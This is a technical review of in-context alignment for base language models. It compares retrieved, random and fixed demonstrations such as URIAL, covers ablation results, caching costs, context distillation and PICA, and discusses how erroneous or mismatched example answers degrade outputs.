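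In the stain example, BM25 would probably put the question about lamb first, because it contains both "red" and "wine". The coffee question shares only common words such as "how" and "a" with the request. Even "stain" and "stains" count as different words unless the program first strips plural endings. Izacard and colleagues call this problem the lexical gap. On 11 of the 15 search tasks in a benchmark, Contriever got more of the relevant documents into the top 100 results than BM25 did. Word matching is still useful when the exact term matters, as with a product name or an error message.

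The difference may be smaller for choosing demonstrations than the stain example suggests. In *Dr.ICL*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared random examples with ones retrieved by BM25 and by the dense retriever GTR. They used PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, on five datasets of questions, maths problems and logical inferences. Both retrievers beat random choice on average. BM25 also needs less memory and runs faster, so it is sensible to try first. Han tested only Contriever, so his results don't show whether matching by meaning is worth the extra memory and time in chat.

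Neither approach accounts for the model that will use the examples. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) criticises similarity search for this, because a demonstration can closely resemble the request and still add little if the model has already learned what it shows.

### Order and template

Han put the most similar demonstration last, right before the new request, but didn't test other orders. This order makes some intuitive sense because language models often give recent text more weight. Liu, Shen and colleagues did test different orders, but their results are only weak evidence for it. On one dataset, GPT-3 got 42.8% of the questions right with the most similar example last and 41.6% with it first. Three random orders scored between the two. On two other datasets, putting the most similar example first was slightly better.

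Later work found larger effects of order. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used ten sets of examples and ten orders for each task, and measured how much accuracy varied when they changed only the set or only the order. Across GPT-5 nano and models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, changing the set caused only about 14% more variation than changing the order. For maths problems in which the model had to write out an answer, the figure was 46%. The best order for one maths dataset did no better than an average order on another. None of these tasks is open-ended chat, but the results give little reason to expect "most similar last" to be a good general rule.

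Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how base models with three to four billion parameters sort sentences into two classes with made-up labels. They traced this ability to attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads match the new sentence to earlier examples in the same class and copy their label. About two dozen others counteract a pull towards the label of the latest example, and when Gao and Gao disabled them, the model became biased towards that label. It is unknown whether the same heads play these roles when a model writes a paragraph of advice.

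The template matters more than its length suggests. In *Take Off the Training Wheels!*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the separator, the short text between a request and its answer. They ran Llama 2 13B with six fixed examples and saved its internal activations at the separator. They then removed the examples and inserted the saved activations while the model answered. Its win rate against text-davinci-003, which Han also used for comparison, was 53.6%. The win rate was 33.7% with neither the examples nor the saved activations, and 59.8% with the examples in the prompt, so the activations at the separator were enough to produce about three quarters of the gain from the examples.

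In another test, they removed the examples after the first ten tokens of the answer. The win rate was 58.1%, almost as high as with the examples present throughout. The opening of an answer seems to determine much of what follows. Once a model has begun "Here are some ways to remove", it is already answering the question. But on a separate test, removing the examples early reduced the score for depth from 4.37 to 3.60 out of 5.

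### What Han measured

Han's pool contained 9,716 opening requests from OpenAssistant, almost all of the roughly 10,000 in the full collection. He used GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers instead of the volunteers', partly to make the style more consistent and partly to weaken the traces of longer conversations. The 300 LIMA test requests included creative writing, brainstorming and open-ended questions. Each system answered every request five times, so GPT-4 judged 1,500 answers per system.

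Han checked that no test request was also in the pool. This check matters more for retrieval than for random examples, because a retriever is good at finding duplicates. In *Dr.ICL*, the dense retriever's top example had the same answer as the new question in 12% of cases on one question-answering dataset. Luo and colleagues looked at 100 of these cases and found that most of the paired questions meant the same thing. Liu, Shen and colleagues had reported large gains from retrieval on this dataset, among others.

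Han's main results for the larger models were as follows. The figures after the ± signs show the spread around each average.

| Model | Further training | Examples in prompt | Wins against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | none | none | 11.4% ± 2.6 |
| Llama 1 13B | none | 3.2 retrieved | 36.7% ± 1.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | none | 10.8 random | 62.9% ± 1.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | none | 9.4 retrieved | 78.4% ± 2.2 |
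| Guanaco 13B | about 9,000 OpenAssistant examples | none | 76.9% ± 0.8 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | about 3 million items (Han's estimate) | none | 84.1% ± 2.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | none | 9.4 retrieved | 88.5% ± 0.7 |

Randomly chosen examples raised Llama 2 13B's win rate from 11.4% to 62.9%. Retrieving the examples instead added another 15.5 points, for a total gain of 67 points. A developer without a retriever could therefore get about three quarters of the improvement by adding random demonstrations from a decent pool to the prompt.

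The 51.5-point gain depends heavily on the starting figure of 11.4%, which seems low. Han describes that run only as direct prompting. If it left out the labels for the question and answer, some of the gain comes from the template, because Lin and colleagues found that labels alone made base models answer consistently. Liu, Li and colleagues tested the same model against the same rival, starting from 33.7% and gaining 26 points with six fixed examples. They used different test requests, a temperature of zero and a correction for length, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the size of the gain clearly depends on the set-up.

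The 15.5-point difference is better evidence because both runs used the same model, template and pool, with GPT-3.5's answers in each, and the difference is much larger than the spread. The random prompts also had slightly more examples, so retrieval's advantage didn't come from having more of them. Example length may have contributed, though. If both kinds of prompt nearly filled the 3,000 tokens, the retrieved examples averaged about 320 tokens and the random ones about 280. Longer examples may have led to longer answers, which judge models tend to rate higher. That seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, but Han doesn't report the lengths of the answers.

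The size of the pool may also have limited how much retrieval helped, since a larger pool is more likely to contain an example close to a given request. When Liu, Shen and colleagues increased their pool from 1,000 questions to 70,000, GPT-3 did better with retrieved examples and about the same with random ones.

### The comparison with fine-tuned models

Guanaco 13B scored 1.5 points below in-context alignment. This is not a fair test of whether nine well-chosen examples in the prompt can do as much as fine-tuning on 9,000, because Guanaco is a fine-tuned version of Llama 1, an older and weaker base model. When Han tried retrieved examples on Llama 1, the win rate was only 36.7%, about 40 points below Guanaco. Llama 1's shorter context window had room for only about three examples, so it is hard to tell whether the low win rate was due to the model or the lack of space.

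The fine-tuned model also won on Llama 2, by 5.7 points. The base model with nine examples came surprisingly close, given that Meta had trained Llama-2-chat on about 28,000 demonstrations and 2.9 million human judgements of which answer was better. It did slightly better than the smaller 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat, which had a win rate of 75.3%.

The gap was wider against a stronger model, the June 2023 version of ChatGPT. Llama-2-chat 13B won or drew 58.0% of its comparisons, while the base model with retrieved examples won or drew 38.0% and Guanaco 32.3%. The base model's lead over Guanaco comes entirely from draws, since Guanaco won more often (18.3% to 16.3%).

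All of these verdicts come from GPT-4, and Han reports no human ratings. They call for particular caution because GPT-4 was judging answers that imitated GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judge models favour "students" trained on their own answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Google's Gemini 1.5, then had GPT-4o and Gemini judge both students. On average, the win rate each judge gave its own student was 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' rates for that student. The effect almost disappeared when they paired GPT-4o with Llama 3.3.

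Their experiment used fine-tuning, but a base model that copies style from its prompt could benefit in the same way. If so, the bias would inflate Han's scores for both random and retrieved examples, and probably wouldn't explain the difference between them. It could affect the comparison with Guanaco more, because Guanaco's training data came from OpenAssistant, where volunteers wrote most of the answers.

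Han's study also does not measure how well human-written answers work as examples, because he left the volunteers' original answers for future research. It is a short, single-author note that uses one pool, one retriever and one set of test requests. Its models date from 2023, and newer base models might gain more or less from retrieval than Llama 2 did.

*Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran, 2025) also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it retrieves the instructions nearest to each question instead of demonstrations. A larger model writes these instructions in advance, with background knowledge, a procedure and common mistakes for each kind of problem. Only the background knowledge helped with questions that the small model always got wrong, so examples of good form may not be enough for hard factual problems.

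### A poem about the elements

Retrieval requires the model to process a new prompt for every request, but it lets a developer read the examples behind any answer. Han read the examples retrieved for a request to write a poem to help someone remember the first ten elements of the periodic table, with a line for each.

None of the five nearest requests in the pool matched both the subject and the form of the new one. The first matched only the subject, since it was for the elements with the highest boiling points. The other four were for poems on unrelated subjects: a "silly king Elon", an angry banana, infinity, and a group of friends who explode while buying bread.

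Llama 2 13B could still combine the two. Han generated four answers and printed one success and one failure. The successful poem goes through all ten elements in order and mostly rhymes, although it gives each element two lines instead of one and wrongly calls boron a metal. The failed answer lists the ten elements correctly but makes no attempt at a poem. The example about boiling points may have caused this, since it asked for a list and, if Han printed the requests in order of similarity, came right before the new request, but one failure is too little evidence to tell. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote a rhyming poem all four times, but at least one of the poems left out neon.

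The mixture of examples was partly luck, because a retriever gives each demonstration a single score that combines subject, form and everything else the encoder has picked up. Luo and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how many chickens and how many rabbits are in a barn if the animals have 35 heads and 94 legs in total. An ordinary retriever may return facts about the animals, when another problem with two unknowns would help the model more. This is one reason they later trained their own retriever.

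The usual procedure also scores each demonstration independently. The top few can therefore be very similar, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*. With a slightly different pool, the five nearest requests might all have been for comic poems, or all about chemistry.

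## Retrieved examples compared with a fixed prompt

To avoid depending on what a retriever finds, a developer can choose a few good examples once and put them before every request. These examples will seldom share a subject with the request, so they mostly show the model how an assistant answers. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, the model may not need much more than that.

### Fourteen invented conversations

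Two years before Han's note, Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried a fixed prompt in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They put 14 fictional conversations between a person and an assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each new request. Two of the researchers wrote both sides of these demonstrations without much planning. They did so before building any of their tests, so they could not have tailored the prompt to the tests. The assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate, but the conversations contain no harmful requests for it to refuse.

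Askell and colleagues used the prompt with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose the better answer, making about 6,000 comparisons. They seemed to prefer models with all 14 conversations slightly over the same models with only one. Askell and colleagues didn't test unprompted models this way, because such models would probably not have kept to a conversation format. The prompt also reduced toxic text, especially in the larger models. On two coding tests, it lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

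They regarded the prompt as a baseline for later methods to beat. They worried, among other things, that a prompted model might only imitate a blend of its training text, and might, for example, imply that it could book a flight.

### URIAL's three examples

Lin and colleagues' method, URIAL, uses a much shorter fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens, or 671 words. It contains a system prompt, which is a general instruction, followed by three examples. Their comparison of base and fine-tuned models had suggested that fine-tuning mostly changes stylistic words, so they concentrated on the style of the answers.

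The three requests ask for common types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. An ordinary answer to the first might just list "Solar energy, wind energy" and so on. URIAL's restyled answers cover the same subject in a different tone and structure. They typically open with a friendly sentence about the question, give numbered points that each have a short label and details, and end with a summary. The answer about the stolen money comforts the user, explains what is wrong with torturing the friend, and suggests better alternatives.

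Lin and colleagues adapted their system prompt from the one for Llama-2-chat. Their version describes the format of the conversation, instructs the assistant to give helpful, polite, honest and harmless answers, and allows it to decline controversial requests.

Lin and colleagues curated the answers in URIAL's prompt themselves, but they took the structure from ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose answers they thought people found more appealing.

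### The comparison on Llama-2-7B

To compare URIAL with retrieval, Lin and colleagues built a pool of about 800,000 demonstrations with fairly long answers. It combined UltraChat, which is model-written, with open-instruct, a set of public collections written by both humans and models. As with Han's pool, the comparison therefore mostly didn't test human-written answers. They retrieved three examples for each new request using the encoder MPNet and the search library FAISS. The comparison also included one other fixed prompt, which had three examples in a plain style. Scores below are out of 5.

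| | Template only | Ordinary fixed examples | Retrieved examples | URIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.05 | 3.32 | 3.98 | 4.22 |
| Clarity | 3.83 | 4.33 | 4.52 | 4.81 |
| Factuality | 3.14 | 3.56 | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Depth | 2.69 | 2.67 | 3.62 | 3.88 |
| Engagement | 3.09 | 3.23 | 4.02 | 4.65 |
| Safety | 1.57 | 1.97 | 2.17 | 4.29 |
| **Mean of all six** | 2.90 | 3.18 | 3.72 | 4.33 |
| Words per answer | 162 | 87 | 157 | 200 |

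Lin and colleagues concluded that well-written, stylistic examples work better than relevant ones retrieved for each request. URIAL did win on every aspect, but more than half of its lead comes from safety. The safety scores differ by 2.12 points, and safety is one of six aspects in the mean, so it contributes

$$\frac{4.29 - 2.17}{6} \approx 0.35$$

of the total difference of about 0.61. Without safety, the averages are 4.03 for retrieved examples and 4.34 for URIAL. The ordinary fixed examples average 3.42. On ordinary requests, then, changing from ordinary fixed examples to retrieved ones brought about twice as much improvement as changing from retrieved examples to URIAL.

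Engagement makes up 40% of the gap that remains. URIAL's friendly openings were meant to make answers engaging, so its advantage here achieved that aim, but a judge model's stylistic bias could exaggerate it. URIAL's answers were also about a quarter longer than those with retrieved examples. URIAL's lead in factuality, where style should matter least, was only 0.16.

The low safety score for retrieval isn't very surprising. URIAL's prompt always includes an example of how to handle a harmful request, whereas a retriever picks requests on a similar subject, whether or not their answers are cautious. The largest difference in the table also comes from scores given by ChatGPT, the weaker of the benchmark's two judge models.

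### Several differences at once

URIAL differs from the retrieved prompts in at least three ways besides using fixed examples: it has restyled answers, a system prompt and a deliberate safety example. Any of these could have produced its lead. The lead doesn't show that fixed examples beat retrieved ones, because the ordinary examples were also fixed and did worse than the retrieved examples on all six aspects.

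In *Take Off the Training Wheels!*, Liu and colleagues tested another fixed prompt, made of three carefully designed examples and a common system prompt, with Llama-2-7B on the same benchmark. The answers averaged 3.82 on the five ordinary aspects and 1.98 on safety, both lower than Lin and colleagues' scores for retrieved examples. Small differences between two separately run studies mean little, but careful design clearly does not guarantee that a fixed prompt will match URIAL's high safety score.

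In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of URIAL mattered by trying every combination of the Markdown format, the system prompt and the examples on Llama 2 base models of three sizes. GPT-4o scored the answers to 100 ordinary and 100 harmful requests from just-eval-instruct. The table gives the mean score across the six aspects.

| Parts of URIAL in the prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
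|---|---|---|---|
| Format, system prompt and examples | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |
| System prompt and examples | 4.34 | 4.49 | 4.77 |
| Format and examples | 4.30 | 4.48 | 4.79 |
| Examples only | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Format and system prompt | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| System prompt only | 3.10 | 3.56 | 1.74 |
| Format only | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| The bare request | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |

The examples matter by far the most. The 7-billion-parameter model with only the examples did better than the 70-billion-parameter model with everything except the examples. When the examples were included, adding or removing the other parts changed the mean by at most 0.15.

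When Huang and colleagues removed the format from the prompts, they took out the Markdown symbols but left the words "Query" and "Answer", except in the run with the bare request. Their experiment therefore shows that the symbols hardly matter when there are examples, but it doesn't show that a model can do without labels.

The system prompt did affect safety in the smallest model. With examples but no Markdown, adding it raised the safety score from 4.17 to 5.00 and lowered helpfulness from 4.36 to 4.25. Even 4.17 is far above the 2.17 that Lin and colleagues measured for retrieved examples, so the system prompt probably explains less than half of URIAL's lead in safety. The comparison is rough because the judge models and prompts differed. Huang and colleagues used a later version of URIAL, which AI2, the research institute behind the method, labels "safer". In that version, the third example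 is about deep-frying a turkey rather than interrogating a suspect.

The system prompt was also unreliable without examples. In 161 of 200 cases, the 70-billion-parameter model with only the system prompt started repeating "Query:" instead of answering. The program cut these responses off at that point, which left them empty and explains the score of 1.74.

Huang and colleagues then kept the three requests but replaced URIAL's answers with GPT-4's, which separates the effect of the careful restyling from that of the choice of requests. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average over the five ordinary aspects barely changed (4.36 with URIAL's answers and 4.39 with GPT-4's), but safety fell from 4.95 to 3.84. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the ordinary average fell slightly, from 4.04 to 3.90, and safety fell from 4.97 to 3.50. The largest model did about equally well with either set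 of answers.

The drop in safety came largely from one answer. GPT-4's reply to the question about torture was sympathetic and advised against revenge, but never directly refused. URIAL's reply includes the sentence "However, I cannot assist with that request." When Huang and colleagues inserted this sentence into GPT-4's reply, the safety score rose from 3.50 to 3.88 in the smallest model and from 3.84 to 4.36 in the middle one. Much of the apparent general advantage of curated examples may therefore come from how one answer handles a harmful request. On ordinary requests, GPT-4's normal style did roughly as well as the style Lin and colleagues worked out by hand.

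Huang and colleagues used the same three requests throughout, so their study can't show whether more relevant requests would have helped.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether retrieval helps, researchers would need to compare fixed and retrieved examples that are alike in every other way. Lin and colleagues' results fill three of the four boxes in the simplest version of this experiment:

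| | Ordinary answers | Restyled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same examples for every request | 3.18 | 4.33 (URIAL) |
| Examples retrieved for each request | 3.72 | no result |

To test the remaining combination, researchers could restyle every answer in a pool and retrieve three examples from it for each request. For a fair comparison, they would draw several fixed sets of three from the same restyled pool and use the same system prompt throughout. They could run every test with and without one shared safety example to separate the effect on safety from the rest. AI2 already publishes a version of URIAL with no refusal in it, which would make part of this easy. Restyling thousands of answers by hand would be expensive, so a model would probably do it, and the answers would no longer be purely human-written.

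No published study seems to have run the whole experiment, but three come close to parts of it.

Han found that retrieved examples beat random ones by 15.5 points. This is good evidence that relevance helps beyond style, because every answer in his pool had GPT-3.5's style, and URIAL imitates the same family of models. However, a good hand-picked set might have done as well as the retrieved examples. Han also used about nine retrieved examples per prompt, while Lin and colleagues used three, so the experiment by Lin and colleagues may have underestimated the benefit of retrieval.

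A second study, *RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025), found almost no benefit from retrieval. It repeated the comparison on Llama-2-7B with GPT-4o as the judge. Ordinary fixed examples scored 3.31, retrieved examples 3.38 and URIAL 4.15. A new fixed set, which the team restyled with GPT-4o, scored 4.16. Safety accounted for only about 36% of the gap between retrieval and URIAL this time. Excluding safety, retrieval averaged 3.51 and URIAL 4.10, a wider gap on ordinary requests than Lin and colleagues found.

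The pool was small, though. Hua and colleagues seem to have retrieved from only 40 candidates, half from UltraChat and half from SORRY-Bench, a collection for testing whether models refuse harmful requests, so most new requests would have had no close match. The ordinary fixed set used three examples from the same pool, chosen because they had worked especially well in earlier tests. Given these disadvantages, it is rather impressive that retrieval kept up. The fixed set also included a safety example, yet it scored only 2.55 on safety, compared with 4.42 for URIAL. Adding a safety example is evidently not enough, and the example's wording or the system prompt must matter too.

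The third study did combine rewritten answers with retrieval, and its method outperformed URIAL. Singla, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models*, started with 16 demonstrations, three from URIAL and 13 from GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo then criticised and rewrote each answer over several rounds, using criteria it selected to suit the request. For each new request, a retriever picked the two most similar demonstrations.

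With retrieved examples, the base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.06 on the five ordinary aspects, compared with 3.56 for URIAL, and Llama 2 70B averaged 4.23, compared with 3.97. Singla and colleagues had also optimised the system prompt, but replacing it with a basic one lowered the averages only to 4.04 and 4.17, so most of the gain came from the examples. The result for Llama 3 8B is harder to trust because its five URIAL scores are identical to those of a different model.

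It is unclear how much of that gain came from retrieval, because Singla and colleagues' main results don't include a comparison with a fixed pair of examples from the same 16. The rewriting may account for most of the gain, since a pool of 16 can't offer a close match for many requests. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, so it scored answers that imitated its own writing. Singla and colleagues left out safety because every method scored highly on it, which is hard to reconcile with retrieval's low safety scores in the other two studies that measured it.

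For now, the evidence favours URIAL over retrieval from an unedited pool, at least on a small 2023 model. It doesn't show that fixed prompts are better than retrieval in general, and retrieval from a well-written pool might be better than either.

### Whether one prompt suits every model

A fixed prompt is easy to copy, but the best one may depend on the model and the language. Lin and colleagues replaced URIAL's three examples with three others and tested them on Mistral-7B. The mean score was 4.64 instead of 4.63, so the subjects of the examples didn't seem to matter much. But they tried only one alternative set, which they had also curated.

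The number of examples seems to matter more on some newer models. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested URIAL-style prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and EuroLLM, a multilingual European model. In English, Llama trailed its fine-tuned version by an average of 0.76 points with three examples and 0.48 with 12, while EuroLLM with 12 slightly outscored its fine-tuned version. In French, six examples worked best overall for both models. EuroLLM did far worse with 24, probably because they no longer fitted in its 4,096-token context window. Future comparisons with retrieval should therefore test each method with several numbers of examples, not just three.

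URIAL can also lower the scores of a model that already behaves like an assistant. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* reports that the fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 7.55 on MT-Bench with an empty prompt and 7.21 with URIAL. Most of the loss was in the second turn, where the score fell from 7.18 to 6.48. Singla and colleagues, by contrast, found that URIAL slightly improved several fine-tuned models on single requests. Some recent base models answer questions without help, so they may react to a fixed prompt more like fine-tuned models do, but these experiments didn't test that.

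### The cost of a different prompt each time

A fixed prompt takes less computation to run than a retrieved one of the same length. When a language model processes a prompt, its attention heads compute a key vector and a value vector for every token, which later tokens use to draw on earlier text. These vectors depend only on the token and the text before it, so a prompt that always starts with the same 1,011 tokens produces the same vectors for them each time. A program can compute these vectors once, store them in a KV cache, and reuse them for every request.

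Retrieved examples change with each request, so the program has to process them anew. It can't store the vectors for each demonstration and join them together, because a demonstration's vectors depend on the text before it. Suppose the new request has 50 tokens. With URIAL in the cache, the model has only those 50 to process before it starts its answer. With 3,000 tokens of retrieved examples, the most Han allowed, it has 3,050, or 61 times as many. Models process a prompt much faster per token than they write an answer, so a single user may hardly notice the delay, but a busy service would have to do the extra work on every request.

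Caching doesn't make a fixed prompt free. The stored vectors take up memory, the prompt still uses part of the context window, and every new token of the answer has to draw on the stored vectors again. To avoid these costs, Askell and colleagues trained a model to behave as if the prompt were there, which they called context distillation. If $C$ is the prompt, $X$ a text from a large collection, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the new one, training minimises

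$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The new model learns to predict without the prompt what the original predicted with it. This differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. For example, a model given the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list doesn't start a new text with 64. Context distillation worked nearly as well as the prompt in most tests, although crowdworkers preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time. But it changes the weights, so it loses the main advantage of in-context alignment, and it isn't suited to prompts that change with every request.

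Liu and colleagues found a way to save much of the cost without training. Their method, PICA (short for progressive in-context alignment), combines the two techniques from their tests on separators. It works in two stages:

1. The model reads the examples $D$, the request $q$ and the separator $s$, and writes the first ten tokens of the answer as usual. Each token is the most likely one under $P(y_i \mid D, q, s, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$. Meanwhile, the program saves the activations at the separator from the first $L$ layers of the network.
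2. The program removes the examples, and the model continues from $P(y_i \mid q, s, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$. In the first $L$ layers, the program replaces the activations at the separator with the saved ones, so the model still gets some of the effect of the examples without having them in the prompt.

PICA stores the effect of the examples in a vector, which is the saved activations. Liu and colleagues chose $L$ for each model by trying different values, and found that about eight opening tokens were enough to match ordinary prompting. The win rates below are against text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 as the judge, and are corrected for length.

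| Base model | Win rate with examples throughout | Win rate with PICA | Speed-up from PICA | Speed-up with no examples at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 45.9% | 5.45 times | 5.81 times |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.8% | 62.8% | 4.83 times | 5.31 times |
| Mistral 7B | 62.0% | 66.4% | 4.93 times | 5.23 times |

PICA was almost as fast as using no examples, and its win rates were three to four points higher than when the examples were kept throughout. The speedup would probably be smaller in everyday use. Liu and colleagues forced every answer to be exactly 4,096 tokens long, while URIAL's answers average about 200 words. PICA saves time only after the tenth token, so it saves less on short answers. They also used no other techniques to speed up generation. Removing a few examples seems unlikely to make a model five times faster if it already caches the prompt, so the advantage over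 a cached fixed prompt is likely to be much smaller.

PICA only partly addresses the objection that retrieval requires a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues used fixed examples. With retrieved examples, the model would still have to process a new set for every request before writing the first ten tokens. It would then save computation by writing the rest of the answer without them.

The method also did poorly on requests for lists, such as one for famous world music artists. The model seems to need the examples again at the start of each list item. This could be a particular problem with prompts like URIAL, whose examples lead the model to answer in numbered points.

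## What makes an example good: correct content, matching answers and style

The model imitates the answers in its examples, whether those examples are fixed or retrieved each time, so bad answers can make its own answers worse. Suppose a demonstration asks why leaves turn yellow in autumn. The answer might be false, or it might be true but belong to a different question. It might also be in an unsuitable style, such as a block of computer code, or be correct but too short to be useful ("Chlorophyll"). Researchers can introduce one of these faults at a time and measure how much worse the model does.

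### When wrong labels hardly matter

The best-known experiment of this kind suggested that correct labels hardly matter. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) gave six language models 16 examples per task, for tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, and replaced every label in the examples with one chosen at random from the task's possible labels. Scores fell by at most about 5 points, and by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. In three of the four settings examined more closely, examples with only wrong labels still gave at least 92% of the benefit of correct ones. The exception was the model GPT-J on classification, where performance dropped by nearly 10%.

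Min and colleagues found that other changes did more damage. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the models they tested, and using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points in models that predict the label directly. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible. The models could apparently already tell a positive review from a negative one.

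However, this experiment randomized whether the labels were correct but kept their style. A random label such as "negative" has the right length, vocabulary and format even when the review is positive. An answer to an open-ended request can run to several paragraphs, which gives the model much more to copy.

### Shuffling the answers to open-ended requests

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* reports a similar experiment on instruction-following with two base models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model was tested with URIAL's three examples, then with three more that a search had selected to raise the MT-Bench score. The table gives first-turn MT-Bench scores, on a scale from 1 to 10.

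| What the prompt contained | Mistral, 3 examples | Llama, 3 examples | Mistral, 6 examples | Llama, 6 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
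| Questions with answers shifted by one place | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Questions with random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |

Examples that contain only answers, without the questions, still show the model the length, layout and tone of the answers, but not how an answer relates to a request. Answers alone gave more than 80% of the gain from complete demonstrations when three examples were used, and about half when six were used.

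A prompt containing only questions, without answers, did worse than one with no examples at all, probably because a list of unanswered questions makes a base model more likely to write more questions. Given the same prompt, a fine-tuned version of Mistral sometimes answered every question in it, and its score fell from 7.92 to 4.29.

When the answers are shifted by one place, the prompt contains the same questions and answers as the complete demonstrations, but each answer follows the wrong question, so any loss must come from the pairing. All four scores were below those with no examples, and Llama's 2.13 with six examples was much lower than the other three. One possible explanation is that Llama learned the shift as a pattern. If each question was followed by the answer to the previous one, Llama would then have answered the last example's question instead of the user's. The study doesn't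 report whether it did.

In one test, the example questions came with random answers from the same category. A coding question might come with the answer to another coding question, so the style was about right but the content was wrong. With three examples, the scores were close to those with no examples, but with six they were clearly lower.

When questions are paired with random answers from other categories, the style is wrong too. A coding question might come with a piece of creative writing, for example. This produced the lowest score in three of the four columns, and scores were 1.13 to 3.13 points lower than with same-category answers. That drop is only a rough measure of how much a suitable style matters, because answers in the same category are also closer in subject.

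The finding that random labels barely matter does not hold for chat. A few mismatched examples can be worse than none, and adding more of them often makes the results even worse.

The table is weaker evidence on how much it helps to include the questions with the answers. The gap between complete demonstrations and answers alone is tiny with three examples and larger with six. But the search chose the three extra examples because they worked well as complete demonstrations on these same MT-Bench questions, which gives the complete version an advantage. Small differences are also unreliable, since Mistral with no examples scored 6.52 in this test and 6.61 in another part of the study.

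### Plausible mistakes

People who write demonstrations rarely attach an answer to the wrong question. They are more likely to give a relevant answer that contains an error, which the shuffling experiment did not test. The closest evidence comes from tasks with short answers. *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced some answers in the candidate pool with either unrelated answers from another task or related but false answers written by GPT-4.

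One example shows how directly a model can copy a demonstration's answer. The new question asks for the smallest structural and functional units of living things, and the demonstration asks for the smallest unit of an organ. When the demonstration's answer was "Cells", Llama 2 7B correctly answered "Cells". When it was "Earth" or "tissues", the model gave that answer instead.

The damage was largest where retrieval had helped most. In the GeoQuery dataset, the model turns geography questions into database queries. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a fine-tuned model.

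| Answers in the pool | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 28.0 | 44.2 |
| 60% related but false | 26.3 | 34.9 |
| 60% unrelated | 14.1 | 10.0 |

Retrieval kept about half of its lead when the wrong answers were plausible, but did worse than random choice when they were unrelated. On the three other datasets where retrieval had started with a clear lead (6 to 10 points), unrelated answers cut it to 1 to 3 points. A retrieved question resembles the new one, which probably makes the model more likely to copy its answer, right or wrong.

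This is a concern for pools such as OpenAssistant's, where volunteers rather than experts checked the answers. Gao and colleagues suggest a way to filter out errors without knowing the right answers. They use perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a demonstration $z$ with tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$, it is

$$\text{Perplexity}(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(z_i \mid z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})\right).$$

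Wrong answers tend to have higher perplexity than right ones. But a correct answer to a hard maths question can also surprise the model more than a wrong answer to an everyday question, so a single cut-off for the whole pool works poorly. Their method therefore compares each demonstration with similar ones:

1. The retriever picks a demonstration in the usual way.
2. The program finds its four nearest neighbours in the pool.
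3. It ranks all five by perplexity.
4. If the chosen demonstration is in the more surprising part of the ranking, the program replaces it with the nearest neighbour from the less surprising part.

On a set of science questions where 60% of the answers were unrelated, this method raised the score with retrieved examples from 29.3 to 48.1. It needs a pool in which most answers are right. Across four datasets, the average gain with retrieved examples fell from 10 points to less than one when the share of unrelated answers rose from 60% to 90%. When every answer was correct, the method slightly lowered scores on four of the six datasets.

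Nobody seems to have tried this filter on a pool of long, human-written chat answers. The filter keeps text that a model predicts well, so it might remove original or unusual writing from such a pool along with mistakes.

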